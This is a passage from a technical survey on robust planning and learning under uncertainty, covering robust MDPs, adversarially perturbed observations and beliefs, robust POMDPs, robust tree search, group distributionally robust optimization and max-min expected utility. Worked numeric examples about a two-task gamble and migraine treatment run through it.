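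The equation relies on rectangularity, the assumption that the adversary's choice at one state and action does not restrict its choice at another. Without this assumption, the problem is NP-hard in general, even for convex uncertainty sets, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

Suppose the adversary can lower the gamble's success rate in A from 1 to 0.9. The gamble is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 in task A, and 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.2 overall. The agent still gambles, and the adversary would have to lower the success rate to about 0.72 to change that choice.

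For a single final choice, wrong dynamics and a wrong belief are hard to tell apart, because both affect the choice only by changing the overall probability that the gamble succeeds. Lowering the success rate in A to 0.72 has the same effect as lowering the belief in A to 0.65. The two errors differ when the agent can still learn, and the difference depends on whether the unknown probabilities stay fixed.

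Xu and Mannor's distributionally robust MDP (2012) treats the transition probabilities as random draws from an unknown distribution, which an adversary picks. (This Xu is not the Xu of the GDR-MDP.) The standard version draws new transition probabilities independently at every step, and the agent never sees them. Grand-Clément shows that a policy's return then depends only on the average transition probabilities. If the set of possible averages is closed and convex, the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP, and some optimal policy needs no memory.

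In the migraine example, if a patient's type changed at random before every attack, drug A would work with probability 0.5 each time, whatever had happened before. The adaptive doctor's expected successes over two attacks would then fall from 1.06 back to 1.00. Likewise, if the adversary at the junction could change the right action between visits, the agent would have to keep choosing at random.

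In a latent MDP, the task stays fixed. Grand-Clément points out that planning is then intractable in general, even with a known distribution over only two models. An adversary that changes the belief over tasks acts on the single draw of the task at the start, so the reduction to a robust MDP does not apply.

### The observed state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, leave the environment alone and let the adversary falsify what the agent sees. In their state-adversarial MDP, the adversary is a function $\nu$ that replaces the true state $s$ with some state from a permitted set $B(s)$, usually one similar to $s$:

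$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu} \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \quad \nu(s) \in B(s).$$

Even when the observation is wrong, the next state still depends on the true $s_t$. For example, a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position can hit a wall. An ordinary POMDP does not describe this problem because it gives sensor errors fixed probabilities, while here the error is whichever one hurts the policy most. A follow-up paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), warns against confusing this problem with the robust MDP.

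Suppose the signals in the two-task example are 90% accurate and the first signal indicates task B. The agent should then assign task A a probability of 0.1, which makes the gamble worth −8. If the adversary flips the signal, the agent assigns task A a probability of 0.9, takes the gamble, and does 11 worse on average than the safe action, which is worth 3. An agent that expects this adversary to control its only signal should ignore the signal and take the safe action.

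If the adversary can flip only one of several signals, the agent can still learn from them. After three signals for A, at least two must be genuine, so the correct belief in A is at least 0.9 and the agent can safely gamble. This is a clear advantage over planning for the worst task.

A false signal can do lasting damage to an agent that keeps a belief. In the basic state-adversarial MDP, a false reading at one step does not affect what the agent sees at the next. But if the agent applies Bayes' rule, a flipped signal shifts its log odds by 2 log 9, or 4.39, and the shift remains in every later belief.

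The worst-case value of a fixed policy satisfies a Bellman equation, so it is easy to compute, but finding a good policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state example in which the adversary's false observations make the usual optimal policy choose the wrong action in every state and earn nothing. A policy that acts at random does better because its actions don't depend on what it observes. They also prove that sometimes no single policy is best in every state.

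Zhang and colleagues bound the damage from false observations by a constant times the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a state and at a permitted false version of it. The constant is $2[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, this is about 19,800, although the loss can never exceed 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance is less than about 0.01. It is more useful as a guide to training. Zhang and colleagues penalize policies that act very differently on similar observations, and report better performance under strong attacks in a range of video games and simulated robot tasks.

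### The belief over tasks

The last adversary, already familiar from the migraine example, changes only the weights that the agent gives to the tasks:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\hat b:\, d_{TV}(\hat b,\, b) \le \xi} \sum_m \hat b(m)\, V_m(\pi).$$

With $\xi = 0.3$, the adversary lowers the belief from 0.9 to 0.6. The gamble is then worth 2, and the agent plays safe. After a second signal for A, the nominal belief is 0.988 and the adversary can lower it only to 0.688, so the gamble is worth 3.76 and the agent takes it. Both choices are correct if the signals are really 60% accurate, because a radius of 0.3 happens to match the agent's error.

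If the radius $\xi$ is above 0.35, the adversary can push the belief in A below the threshold of 0.65 even when the agent is certain of A. The agent then never gambles, whatever evidence it sees, and behaves exactly as if it were planning for the worst task.

Xu and colleagues compare adversaries of this kind in a theorem about any fixed policy. Take the gene example, with a belief of 0.5 in "carrier" and a 0.8 share of responders among carriers only. Consider the policy of giving drug A for one attack, with $\xi = 0.2$:

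- If the adversary moves the belief over groups, the probability of "carrier" falls to 0.3 and that of "responder" to 0.24. Drug A works with probability 0.42.
- If it moves the belief over tasks directly, the probability of "responder" falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and drug A works with probability 0.40.
- If it picks the worst group or the worst task, the patient is certain to be a non-responder, and drug A works with probability 0.30.

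In general, the value under the worst group belief is at least as high as under each of the other three adversaries. The policy is the same in each case, so a higher value means only that the adversary is weaker. An adversary that changes only the group belief cannot change the 80% share of responders among carriers, so the doctor has no protection if that share is wrong.

### Judging the policy by another belief, or giving it a false one

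"Robust to belief error" can mean two things. Under evaluation ambiguity, the policy acts on the belief that the agent has computed, and the adversary chooses another belief under which to average the return. Under input corruption, the average uses the correct belief, but the adversary chooses the belief that the policy receives. If $\pi(b)$ is the policy's behavior when it receives belief $b$, the two worst cases are

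$$\min_{\hat b} \sum_m \hat b(m)\, V_m(\pi(b)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\hat b} \sum_m b(m)\, V_m(\pi(\hat b)).$$

The two can favor opposite policies. With $b = 0.9$ and a radius of 0.3, three simple policies have these expected returns:

| Policy | No error | Worst evaluation belief | Worst input belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble if the belief is above 0.65 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Always gamble | 8 | 2 | 8 |
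| Always play safe | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Evaluation ambiguity favors playing safe, while input corruption favors always gambling, because a policy that ignores its input cannot be misled by it. But always gambling is a poor policy if the correct belief is 0.4, because the gamble is then worth −2. An input of 0.65 could have come from a correct belief of 0.9 or 0.4, so a policy that does as well as possible in one case does badly in the other. Some state-adversarial MDPs have no best policy because of the same conflict.

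The same mistake can fit both descriptions. Suppose the agent gives a task probability 0.9 when the correct probability is 0.6. In the first description, the agent acts on 0.9 but its actions are evaluated under 0.6, so the ambiguity set surrounds the computed belief. In the second, the correct belief is 0.6 but a faulty inference module gives the policy 0.9, so the set surrounds the correct belief. A deployed agent has only the belief it computed, so evaluation ambiguity is the natural choice when it plans. A designer who trains a policy in a simulator can compute the correct belief and corrupt it on purpose.

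Xu and colleagues define the GDR-MDP's objective as evaluation ambiguity, but their training method corrupts the input by feeding perturbed beliefs to the value network. In their tests, they made the likelihoods in Bayes' rule inaccurate, so the policies received false beliefs. The results are therefore more direct evidence about input corruption than about the stated objective. A comparison agent trained against perturbed physical states instead of beliefs failed to learn in all three test environments.

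### Separate doubts about the model and the hidden state

An agent may distrust both its belief and its model. The economists Hansen and Sargent (2005), in *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment*, study a decision maker who cannot see part of the state and updates a belief about it by Bayes' rule. They use one operator for doubts about the model given the hidden state, and another for doubts about the probabilities of the hidden state itself. With the task as the hidden state, the two operators are

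$$T^1 W(m) = -\theta_1 \log \sum_x p_m(x)\, e^{-W(x)/\theta_1}, \qquad T^2 W = -\theta_2 \log \sum_m b(m)\, e^{-W(m)/\theta_2}.$$

Here $x$ is what happens next and $W$ is the value that follows. $T^1$ replaces the ordinary average over outcomes within a task, and $T^2$ replaces the average over tasks. Each gives the result of a game in which an adversary distorts the probabilities to lower the average of $W$, but incurs a penalty of $\theta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distorted probabilities from the nominal ones. A small $\theta$ penalizes distortion only lightly, and as $\theta$ grows, each operator approaches the ordinary average.

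Suppose that in the agent's nominal model, the gamble succeeds 90% of the time in A and never in B. At a belief of 0.9, the gamble is worth 6.2 if the agent has no doubts. With both penalties set to 10, doubt about the model alone lowers the gamble's value in A from 8 to 5.06 and its overall value to 3.55. Doubt about the task alone lowers the overall value to 3.91. An agent with only one of these doubts would still gamble, but with both, the value falls to 2.05 and the agent plays safe. A designer who tests each source of error separately could miss this change in behavior.

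The divergence penalty also gives no protection against outcomes that have zero probability under the nominal model, because it is infinite for any distribution that gives them positive probability. If the gamble always succeeds in A under the agent's model, $T^1$ leaves its value there at 10, however small $\theta_1$ is. But a total variation set of radius 0.1 allows a success rate of 0.9.

Hansen and Sargent also find that worst-case beliefs about the hidden state at different times can be inconsistent, although those about observable quantities are consistent. *Robust hidden Markov LQG problems* later applied both operators to problems with linear dynamics, quadratic rewards and Gaussian noise, where one can compute them by solving two-player zero-sum games.

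### Robust POMDPs

A robust POMDP combines a hidden state with uncertain probabilities. Nakao, Jiang and Shen (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity*, keep a single belief $b$ over states and let the adversary change the probabilities of transitions and observations. In each period the agent acts, and the adversary, having seen the action, picks a distribution $\mu$ from an ambiguity set. Nature draws the probabilities $p$ from $\mu$, and then the next state $s'$ and the observation $o$ from $p$. At the end of the period the agent learns $p$ as well as $o$. The value satisfies

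$$V(b) = \max_a \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{D}_a} \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mu}\Bigl[\sum_s b(s) \Bigl( r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s', o} p(s', o \mid s, a)\, V(b') \Bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $b'$ is the Bayesian update that uses the true $p$.

The problem stays manageable because the agent learns $p$ afterwards. Nakao and colleagues argue that this is realistic in some applications. In a flu season, for example, later data on humidity, travel and the evolution of the virus can show how transmission worked in the past week. But assuming that the agent learns $p$ also rules out an important source of belief error. If the agent in the two-task example found out after its first signal that signals are 60% accurate, it would compute the correct belief, 0.6. Nakao and colleagues' model protects an agent against surprises in the coming period, but not against errors already in $b$.

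Without this information, one belief is no longer enough. Nakao and colleagues discuss work by Rasouli and Saghafian (2018), in which the agent has to keep a set of beliefs. If signals might be 60% or 90% accurate, for example, the set contains both 0.6 and 0.9 after one signal for A. The agent must also track the reward it would expect to have collected so far under each model. An adversary that has to pick one model for the entire episode minimizes the total reward, so the model with the lowest expected future reward may not be the worst overall. Such a set of beliefs follows from explicit doubts about the likelihoods, whereas a total variation set needs someone to choose a radius.

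Nakao and colleagues test their method on a simulated influenza epidemic. The government can choose among three levels of control or pay for better inspection, and it is unsure how well the strictest level works. They compare a policy that trusts the estimated probabilities, their distributionally robust policy, and a policy robust to the worst individual probabilities. Rewards are negative because they count infections and costs:

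| Policy | Median, estimated probabilities | Median, worst-case distribution | Worst 5% cutoff, worst-case distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary POMDP | −541 | −610 | −696 |
| Distributionally robust | −559 | −590 | −678 |
| Robust | −570 | −586 | −692 |

The distributionally robust policy gives up 18 when the estimates are right and gains 20 in the median under its own worst case. In that worst case, the fully robust policy has a slightly better median but a worse tail. In another experiment, with uncertainty about what happens if the government does nothing, a larger ambiguity set made the robust policy pay for inspection at a lower probability of an epidemic. Planning for errors in the dynamics can make an agent gather more information as well as act more cautiously.

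*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) starts with a finished policy and a minimum acceptable value, and calculates how far the observation probabilities can depart from the model before the policy's value falls below that minimum. Suppose the agent in the two-task example gambles after a signal for A and plays safe after a signal for B. If signals are correct with probability $q$, its average payoff is $10q - 3.5$. This is at least 3, the payoff from always playing safe, as long as $q$ is at least 0.65. The policy therefore tolerates a drop of 0.25 from the assumed accuracy of 0.9, but the true accuracy of 0.6 is outside that margin. This analysis needs no ambiguity set in advance, though someone still has to judge whether a drop of 0.25 is plausible. It concerns errors in the observation model, like the other robust POMDPs here but unlike the adversarial-belief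 POMDP of Bovy and colleagues.

### What recent robust tree search assumes

Tree search simulates a branching set of possible futures to plan for the current situation only. Three robust versions from 2025 and 2026 assume that the agent sees the state and that the true transition probabilities are close to those of a nominal model.

Shazman and colleagues' Robust Sparse Sampling draws a fixed number of next states for every action and repeats this to a fixed depth. The number of samples it needs does not depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the depth. The method uses total variation sets, which let the adversary move some probability to the worst state anywhere, including states that the nominal model never reaches. Finding that state could require searching the entire state space. Shazman and colleagues avoid this by assuming non-negative rewards and an inescapable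 failure state with zero reward, so the lowest possible value is always zero.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary change rewards as well as transitions, and concentrates the search on promising actions. The error in the estimated value shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of simulations. This is the same rate as for ordinary tree search, and it means that halving the error takes about four times as many simulations. According to *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026), the method's worst-case calculation still depends on the full state space, which limits the size of problem it can handle.

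Massas and Indelman use only the states already in the tree and track the probability that leads elsewhere. Suppose a policy has ten steps left, each with a reward between 0 and 1. At each step, some fraction of the probability lies on paths in the tree. If these fractions add up to at least 8 under every admissible model, paths outside the tree can contribute at most 2. The policy's true worst-case value is therefore between the value calculated from the tree and that value plus 2. These bounds hold with certainty and tighten as the tree grows, and the search can stop once they show that one action is best.

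An agent that doesn't know its task could use any of these methods by treating the pair $(b, s)$ as the state. But the adversary would then change the predicted observations rather than the belief. Suppose the agent believes with probability 0.9 that it is in task A and thinks signals are 90% accurate. It predicts a signal for A with probability 0.82. If an adversary can move the belief by up to 0.3, the prediction can range from 0.58 to 0.90. If it can move the prediction by up to 0.3, the range is 0.52 to 1, although neither task produces signals for A more than 90% of the time. The adversary can also choose separately at each point in the tree, so the environment can behave like A at one step and like B at the next. The agent may therefore be too cautious, because it plans for environments that contradict what it knows about its tasks.

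Shazman and colleagues mention Sharma and colleagues' planner as an alternative. It protects against errors in the prior over models, but requires the uncertainty about transitions to have a specific parametric form.

The table below compares the adversaries, using the two-task example at a nominal belief of 0.9 except where it says otherwise.

| What the adversary changes | Effect in the example | Protects against | Misses |
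|---|---|---|---|
| The task | It picks B, and the agent plays safe at every belief | Any error in the weights of the listed tasks | Tasks missing from the list; the value of evidence when one task is always worst |
| Transition probabilities | The success rate in A falls from 1 to 0.9; the gamble is worth 6.2 and the agent takes it | A wrong model of how the environment responds | False observations; a wrong belief about a fixed task |
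| The observed state | A flipped first signal turns a belief of 0.1 into 0.9 | Sensor faults and tampering within the permitted set | Changed dynamics; a wrong prior |
| The belief used to judge the policy | With $\xi = 0.3$, the belief falls to 0.6 and the agent plays safe | Wrong priors and likelihoods, if the resulting belief error is at most $\xi$ | Larger belief errors; wrong returns within a task |
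| The belief given to the policy | An input of 0.6 makes a threshold policy earn 3 instead of 8 | Faulty inference and tampering with the belief | Wrong task weights in the training simulator |
| Transition and observation probabilities that the agent later learns (Nakao and colleagues) | The success rate in A may fall, but the belief of 0.9 stands | Uncertainty about the coming period | Errors already in the belief; likelihoods that the agent never learns |
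| The model and the distribution over hidden states (Hansen and Sargent) | With a nominal success rate of 0.9 in A and both penalties at 10, the gamble's value falls from 6.2 to 2.05 and the agent plays safe | Errors in the model and the belief together | Anything to which the nominal model gives zero probability |

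## How the problem differs from group robustness in supervised learning

In the group distributionally robust MDP (GDR-MDP) of Xu and colleagues, the agent plans for the worst belief over task groups. The method shares some of its mathematics with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a classifier to do well on every group in its data, including rare ones. Both methods assume an adversary that shifts weight towards the groups with the worst results. Group DRO uses this adversary only during training, on a fixed dataset, and the trained classifier does not keep a running estimate of which group it is dealing with.

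### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, treat the training data as a mixture of known groups. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, group DRO solves

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $q$ can be any set of group weights that add up to 1. The two sides are equal because an average cannot exceed its largest term, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on one group. The trainer needs to know the group of every training example, but the model does not receive this information at test time.

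The algorithm alternates between updating the group weights and updating the model. It draws an example from some group, multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight. Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 2 and 0.5. With $\eta = 0.1$, one example from each group moves the weights to about 0.54 and 0.46. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. The guarantee does not cover neural networks, because their losses are non-convex.

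Sagawa and colleagues' best-known experiment uses Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. Most waterbirds appear over water, so a network can learn to judge by the background. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. They fine-tuned a standard image network and measured its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

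With the usual settings, the network fitted every training image, including the rare ones, which left little error for the adversary to exploit. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60.0% with ordinary training and 76.9% with group DRO. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, it was 41.1% with both. A strong penalty on large network weights kept the network from fitting every image, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was then 21.3% with ordinary training and 84.6% with group DRO. This gap exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because the penalty made ordinary training worse. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training and 91.4% with group DRO, while average accuracy was 97.0% and 93.5% respectively.

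Much of that gain does not require an adversary, since drawing examples from each group equally often gave 88.0%. But on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, equal sampling reached only 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

### Later results, and shifts inside groups

Later comparisons of group DRO with ordinary training are mixed. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 70.6% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. Average accuracy was lower with group DRO, at 81.8% compared with 85.4%. On one of the datasets in *Change is Hard* (2023), the worst-group accuracies were 6.0% for group DRO and 5.7% for ordinary training, a difference well within the variation between runs.

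Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested image classifiers with little data and a very strong false correlation, which was also present in the validation data. With so few minority examples, they could not tune the methods reliably. The most consistent method needed no group labels and added altered images to the training data to break the false correlation. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the false correlation, so their results are weaker evidence about using it from the start.

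Group DRO also assumes that the training examples represent each group well. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, drop this assumption. Their adversary picks the group weights $\beta$ and also replaces each group's distribution $P_g$ with a nearby one, $Q_g$:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Bigl\{ \sum_g \beta_g Q_g : \; W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \epsilon_g \text{ for every } g \Bigr\}.$$

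The condition on the distance $W_\infty$ means, roughly, that the adversary can move each example's representation inside the network by at most $\epsilon_g$. This limit is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, so a group with a hundredth as many examples as another gets a limit ten times as large. Setting every $\epsilon_g$ to zero gives group DRO. In training, the algorithm first shifts an example's representation in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the group weights and the model much as before.

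To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed the smallest group in CelebA, blond men, so that none wore glasses in the training images and all wore them in the test images. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on the original dataset and 59.8% on the changed one. The new method reached 90.4% and 72.1%. In a similar test on Waterbirds, with different species in training and testing, the gap was only two percentage points.

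The GDR-MDP has the same gap, because its adversary cannot change the weights $\mu_z(m)$ inside a group. In the gene example, if 60% of carriers are responders instead of 80%, drug A's success rate can fall to 0.39, below the worst case of 0.42 that the doctor planned for. A set with separate radii for the groups and for the tasks inside them would account for errors in these weights.

### Between the average and the worst group

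In the sequential problem, returns take the place of losses. Let $V_z(\pi) = \sum_m \mu_z(m) V_m(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in group $z$. Suppose the adversary picks one belief for the whole episode and may pick any distribution over groups. Then

$$\min_{\hat b} \sum_z \hat b(z)\, V_z(\pi) = \min_z V_z(\pi),$$

because an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. The max-min policy is then the one with the highest worst-group return, just as group DRO seeks the model with the lowest worst-group loss.

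A smaller set around the belief $b$ gives a value in between:

$$\min_z V_z(\pi) \;\le\; \min_{\hat b:\, d_{TV}(\hat b,\, b) \le \xi} \sum_z \hat b(z)\, V_z(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_z b(z)\, V_z(\pi).$$

The upper limit holds because the set contains $b$ itself. Since the inequalities hold for every policy, they also hold for the best achievable values: the optimal robust value lies between the best worst-group return and the best average return. (Xu and colleagues prove the lower limit as part of their theorem comparing group-level and task-level sets.)

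To find the middle value, take up to $\xi$ of probability from the groups with the highest returns and give it to the group with the lowest. Suppose a policy earns 10, 4 and −2 in three groups, to which the agent gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Radius $\xi$ | Worst belief in the set | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0.3, 0.7) | −0.2 |
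| 0.8 or more | (0, 0, 1) | −2.0 |

Moving the first 0.1 of probability to the worst group lowers the return by 1.2. Once the best group has no probability left, moving another 0.1 lowers the return by only 0.6, because that probability comes from a group that earns less. The return falls to that of the worst group at a radius of 0.8, since that group already had a probability of 0.2.

Supervised methods can use intermediate sets too. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Its adversary can move the group proportions up to a fixed total variation distance from those in the training data, and can also alter the prompts and the recorded preferences. At the group level, its set is the same kind as the GDR-MDP's, except that it stays centered on the training proportions.

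### What changes when the agent infers the group

| | Group DRO | Planning against a set around the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Members of a group | Training examples | Tasks that the agent may face |
| Ambiguity set | Every mixture of the groups, fixed before training | Beliefs near the nominal belief, which moves as the agent observes |
| Knowledge of the group in use | The model makes one prediction from one input | The agent updates a probability for each group during the episode |
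| Effect of a decision | The next example stays the same | The action affects the next state and the evidence it provides |

In the GDR-MDP, the agent starts every episode with equal probabilities for the groups and updates them with Bayes' rule as it gathers evidence. The center of the ambiguity set therefore depends on how the agent interprets that evidence, and this affects which errors the set covers.

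In the two-task example with a single signal, the agent thinks the signal is 90% accurate, but the true figure is 60%. A designer who follows the supervised approach might put a set of radius 0.3 around the prior of 0.5, so that the prior probability of A could be as low as 0.2. If the signal were 90% accurate, gambling after a signal for A and playing safe after a signal for B would earn 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3 in task A and 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7 in task B. Even at the worst prior, this policy would average 3.22, more than the 3 from always playing safe, so it is the max-min policy. But at the true accuracy of 60% and a prior of 0.5, it averages only 2.5.

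With the same radius around the computed belief of 0.9, the agent chooses the safe option and earns 3. So a set around the prior protects against a wrong mix of tasks, and a set around the current belief can also protect against misread evidence.

When the agent interprets its evidence correctly, a moving set of fixed radius around its belief can keep it needlessly cautious long after the evidence has shown which task it faces. By contrast, a set around the prior has less effect as evidence accumulates.

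The agent's actions can also stop the set from moving. The migraine doctor with a belief of 0.64 and a radius of 0.3 chooses drug B, which provides no evidence about the patient's type. If the doctor plans for one attack at a time, neither the belief nor the choice ever changes. Group DRO doesn't have this problem because its training examples don't depend on the classifier's predictions.

### Reweighting tasks while training a policy

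Some reinforcement learning methods apply the supervised approach to tasks. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, train agents for the conditional value at risk (CVaR) over tasks, which is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes the return in the worst task. CVaR is also the result of a limited reweighting:

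$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \min_q \Bigl\{ \sum_m q(m)\, V_m(\pi) : \; 0 \le q(m) \le \mu(m)/\alpha, \; \sum_m q(m) = 1 \Bigr\}.$$

If four equally likely tasks have returns of 10, 8, 4 and −2, the average is 5. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the adversary can at most double each task's weight, so it puts 0.5 on each of the two worst tasks and the value falls to 1. *WILDS* (2020) describes a supervised version of this idea, in which training for the worst subpopulation of a given size ensures some level of performance on smaller sets of predefined groups, without using group labels.

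Greenberg and colleagues' agents still infer their task from the episode's history, but the adversary reweights the task distribution, which is a prior. With two equally likely tasks and $\alpha = 0.625$, the adversary can give either task a weight of up to 0.8. This allows the same set of distributions as the one around the prior in the two-task example, so an agent trained on 90% accurate signals would again gamble after a signal for A, even if real signals were only 60% accurate.

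The method's proof depends on another similarity to supervised learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, CVaR averages the return over the worst runs, and changing the policy changes how likely those runs are. This biases the policy gradient estimate when the algorithm uses a learned value function to reduce noise. CVaR over tasks avoids this bias because the policy does not affect how often each task occurs, just as a classifier does not affect the proportions of groups in its data.

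A simple version of the method, which trains only on the lowest-scoring tasks in each batch, failed to learn in every test with a simulated running cheetah. The main version, RoML, instead samples difficult tasks more often, which requires control over the choice of training tasks. Greenberg and colleagues compared it with two existing algorithms in 18 experiments on simulated robots, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and 30 training runs each. RoML had a higher CVaR in all 18. For a cheetah whose mass varied between tasks, CVaR rose from 1,072 to 1,259, but in another experiment only from 1,140 to 1,141. The average return improved in five of the 18.

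*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reweights the prompts used to train a language model on mathematics. The method sorts prompts into bins by how often the model has recently solved them in eight attempts. Prompts in bins with a high average loss count for more in each update. A prompt changes bins when the model's success rate on it changes enough.

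In an idealized form, with the bins held fixed during each step, the method minimizes

$$\frac{1}{\eta} \log \sum_{z=1}^{Z} e^{\eta L_z(\theta)},$$

where $L_z$ is the loss on bin $z$, $Z$ is the number of bins and $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights favor difficult bins. The result exceeds the worst bin's loss by at most $(\log Z)/\eta$. It is a smooth version of group DRO, and up to a constant it is also the Hansen–Sargent operator for doubt about the hidden state, with equal nominal weights on the bins and losses in place of values.

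Panaganti and colleagues trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 63.7% of benchmark problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 56.3% under a standard method that weights all prompts equally. The other two models gained about five percentage points each. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run and measure overall performance. In a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%, compared with 37.7% for group DRO with fixed classes of problems.

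The bins in this method change with the model's progress during training, whereas a belief over task groups changes within a single episode as the agent makes observations. The trained language model has no estimate of which bin a new problem belongs to, and so has no ambiguity set around such an estimate to make its answer more cautious.

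## Writing the max-min objective for a whole episode

Greenberg and colleagues' reweighting of tasks during training is one case of a more general objective, in which an adversary picks a single belief over tasks and keeps it for the whole episode. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the ambiguity set around the nominal belief $b$, and let $\Pi$ contain every policy that may use the full history and may choose actions at random. The objective is

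$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \min_{\hat b \in \mathcal{B}} U(\pi, \hat b), \qquad U(\pi, \hat b) = \sum_m \hat b(m)\, V_m(\pi),$$

where $V_m(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in task $m$. The agent commits to a policy, the adversary picks $\hat b$, chance draws the task from $\hat b$, and the episode runs. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, study this objective for sets of priors. It also works partway through an episode, with the current belief as $b$ and the remaining return as $V_m$.

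### One belief, many later beliefs

Suppose the migraine doctor has two attacks to treat and an initial belief of 0.4 in "responder". The adaptive plan, which switches from drug A to drug B only if A fails, yields 1.54 expected successes with a responder and 0.74 with a non-responder. With a radius of 0.05, the adversary lowers the belief to 0.35, and the plan yields 0.35 × 1.54 + 0.65 × 0.74 = 1.02. Giving drug B twice yields 1.00, so the doctor keeps the adaptive plan until the radius reaches 0.075. With only one attack left, A and B would tie at a belief of 0.4, and the doctor would choose B at any radius above zero. Starting with A tolerates some error in the belief when there are two attacks because the doctor can learn from the first.

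The adversary chooses only the initial belief, and Bayes' rule then determines how that belief changes with each outcome. If the adversary chooses 0.35, the belief rises to 0.589 after a success with A and falls to 0.133 after a failure. A per-step adversary could instead pick a new belief after each attack.

As long as $b$ gives both tasks nonzero probability, a different prior only multiplies the odds between them by a constant (here about 0.81), so the agent can still use its nominal belief to summarize the history.

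Changing $\hat b$ changes only the weights in the average and leaves every $V_m(\pi)$ the same. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) uses this to bound the effect of a wrong prior on a trained agent that gathers evidence until it is ready to answer. If the prior shifts by a total variation distance $d$ and the agent never takes more than $T_{\max}$ steps, its expected number of steps changes by at most $d\,T_{\max}$. With a limit of 50 steps and a shift of 0.1, that is at most 5 steps. The return of the doctor's plan differs by 0.8 between the two types of patient, so for $d = 0.05$ the same kind of bound gives 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, which equals the drop from 1.06 to 1.02.

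A set around the belief does not protect the plan against errors in the drugs' success rates, and those errors would make the doctor misinterpret the next attack.

### Where the max-min rule comes from

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule its standard foundation in economics in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989). They start with a person's preferences among options whose results depend on an unknown state of the world (here, the task) and work out which preferences the rule can describe.

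Three of their assumptions are familiar from ordinary expected utility. The person can rank all the options consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an option that is at least as good in every task is at least as good overall. The other two concern random mixtures:

- Certainty independence: if someone prefers $f$ to $g$, the preference survives when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same option whose result does not depend on the task.
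- Uncertainty aversion: if someone is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences meet these five conditions exactly when there are a utility function and a closed, convex set of probability distributions such that ranking options by their lowest expected utility over the set reproduces the preferences. The preferences determine the set uniquely unless the person is indifferent among all options.

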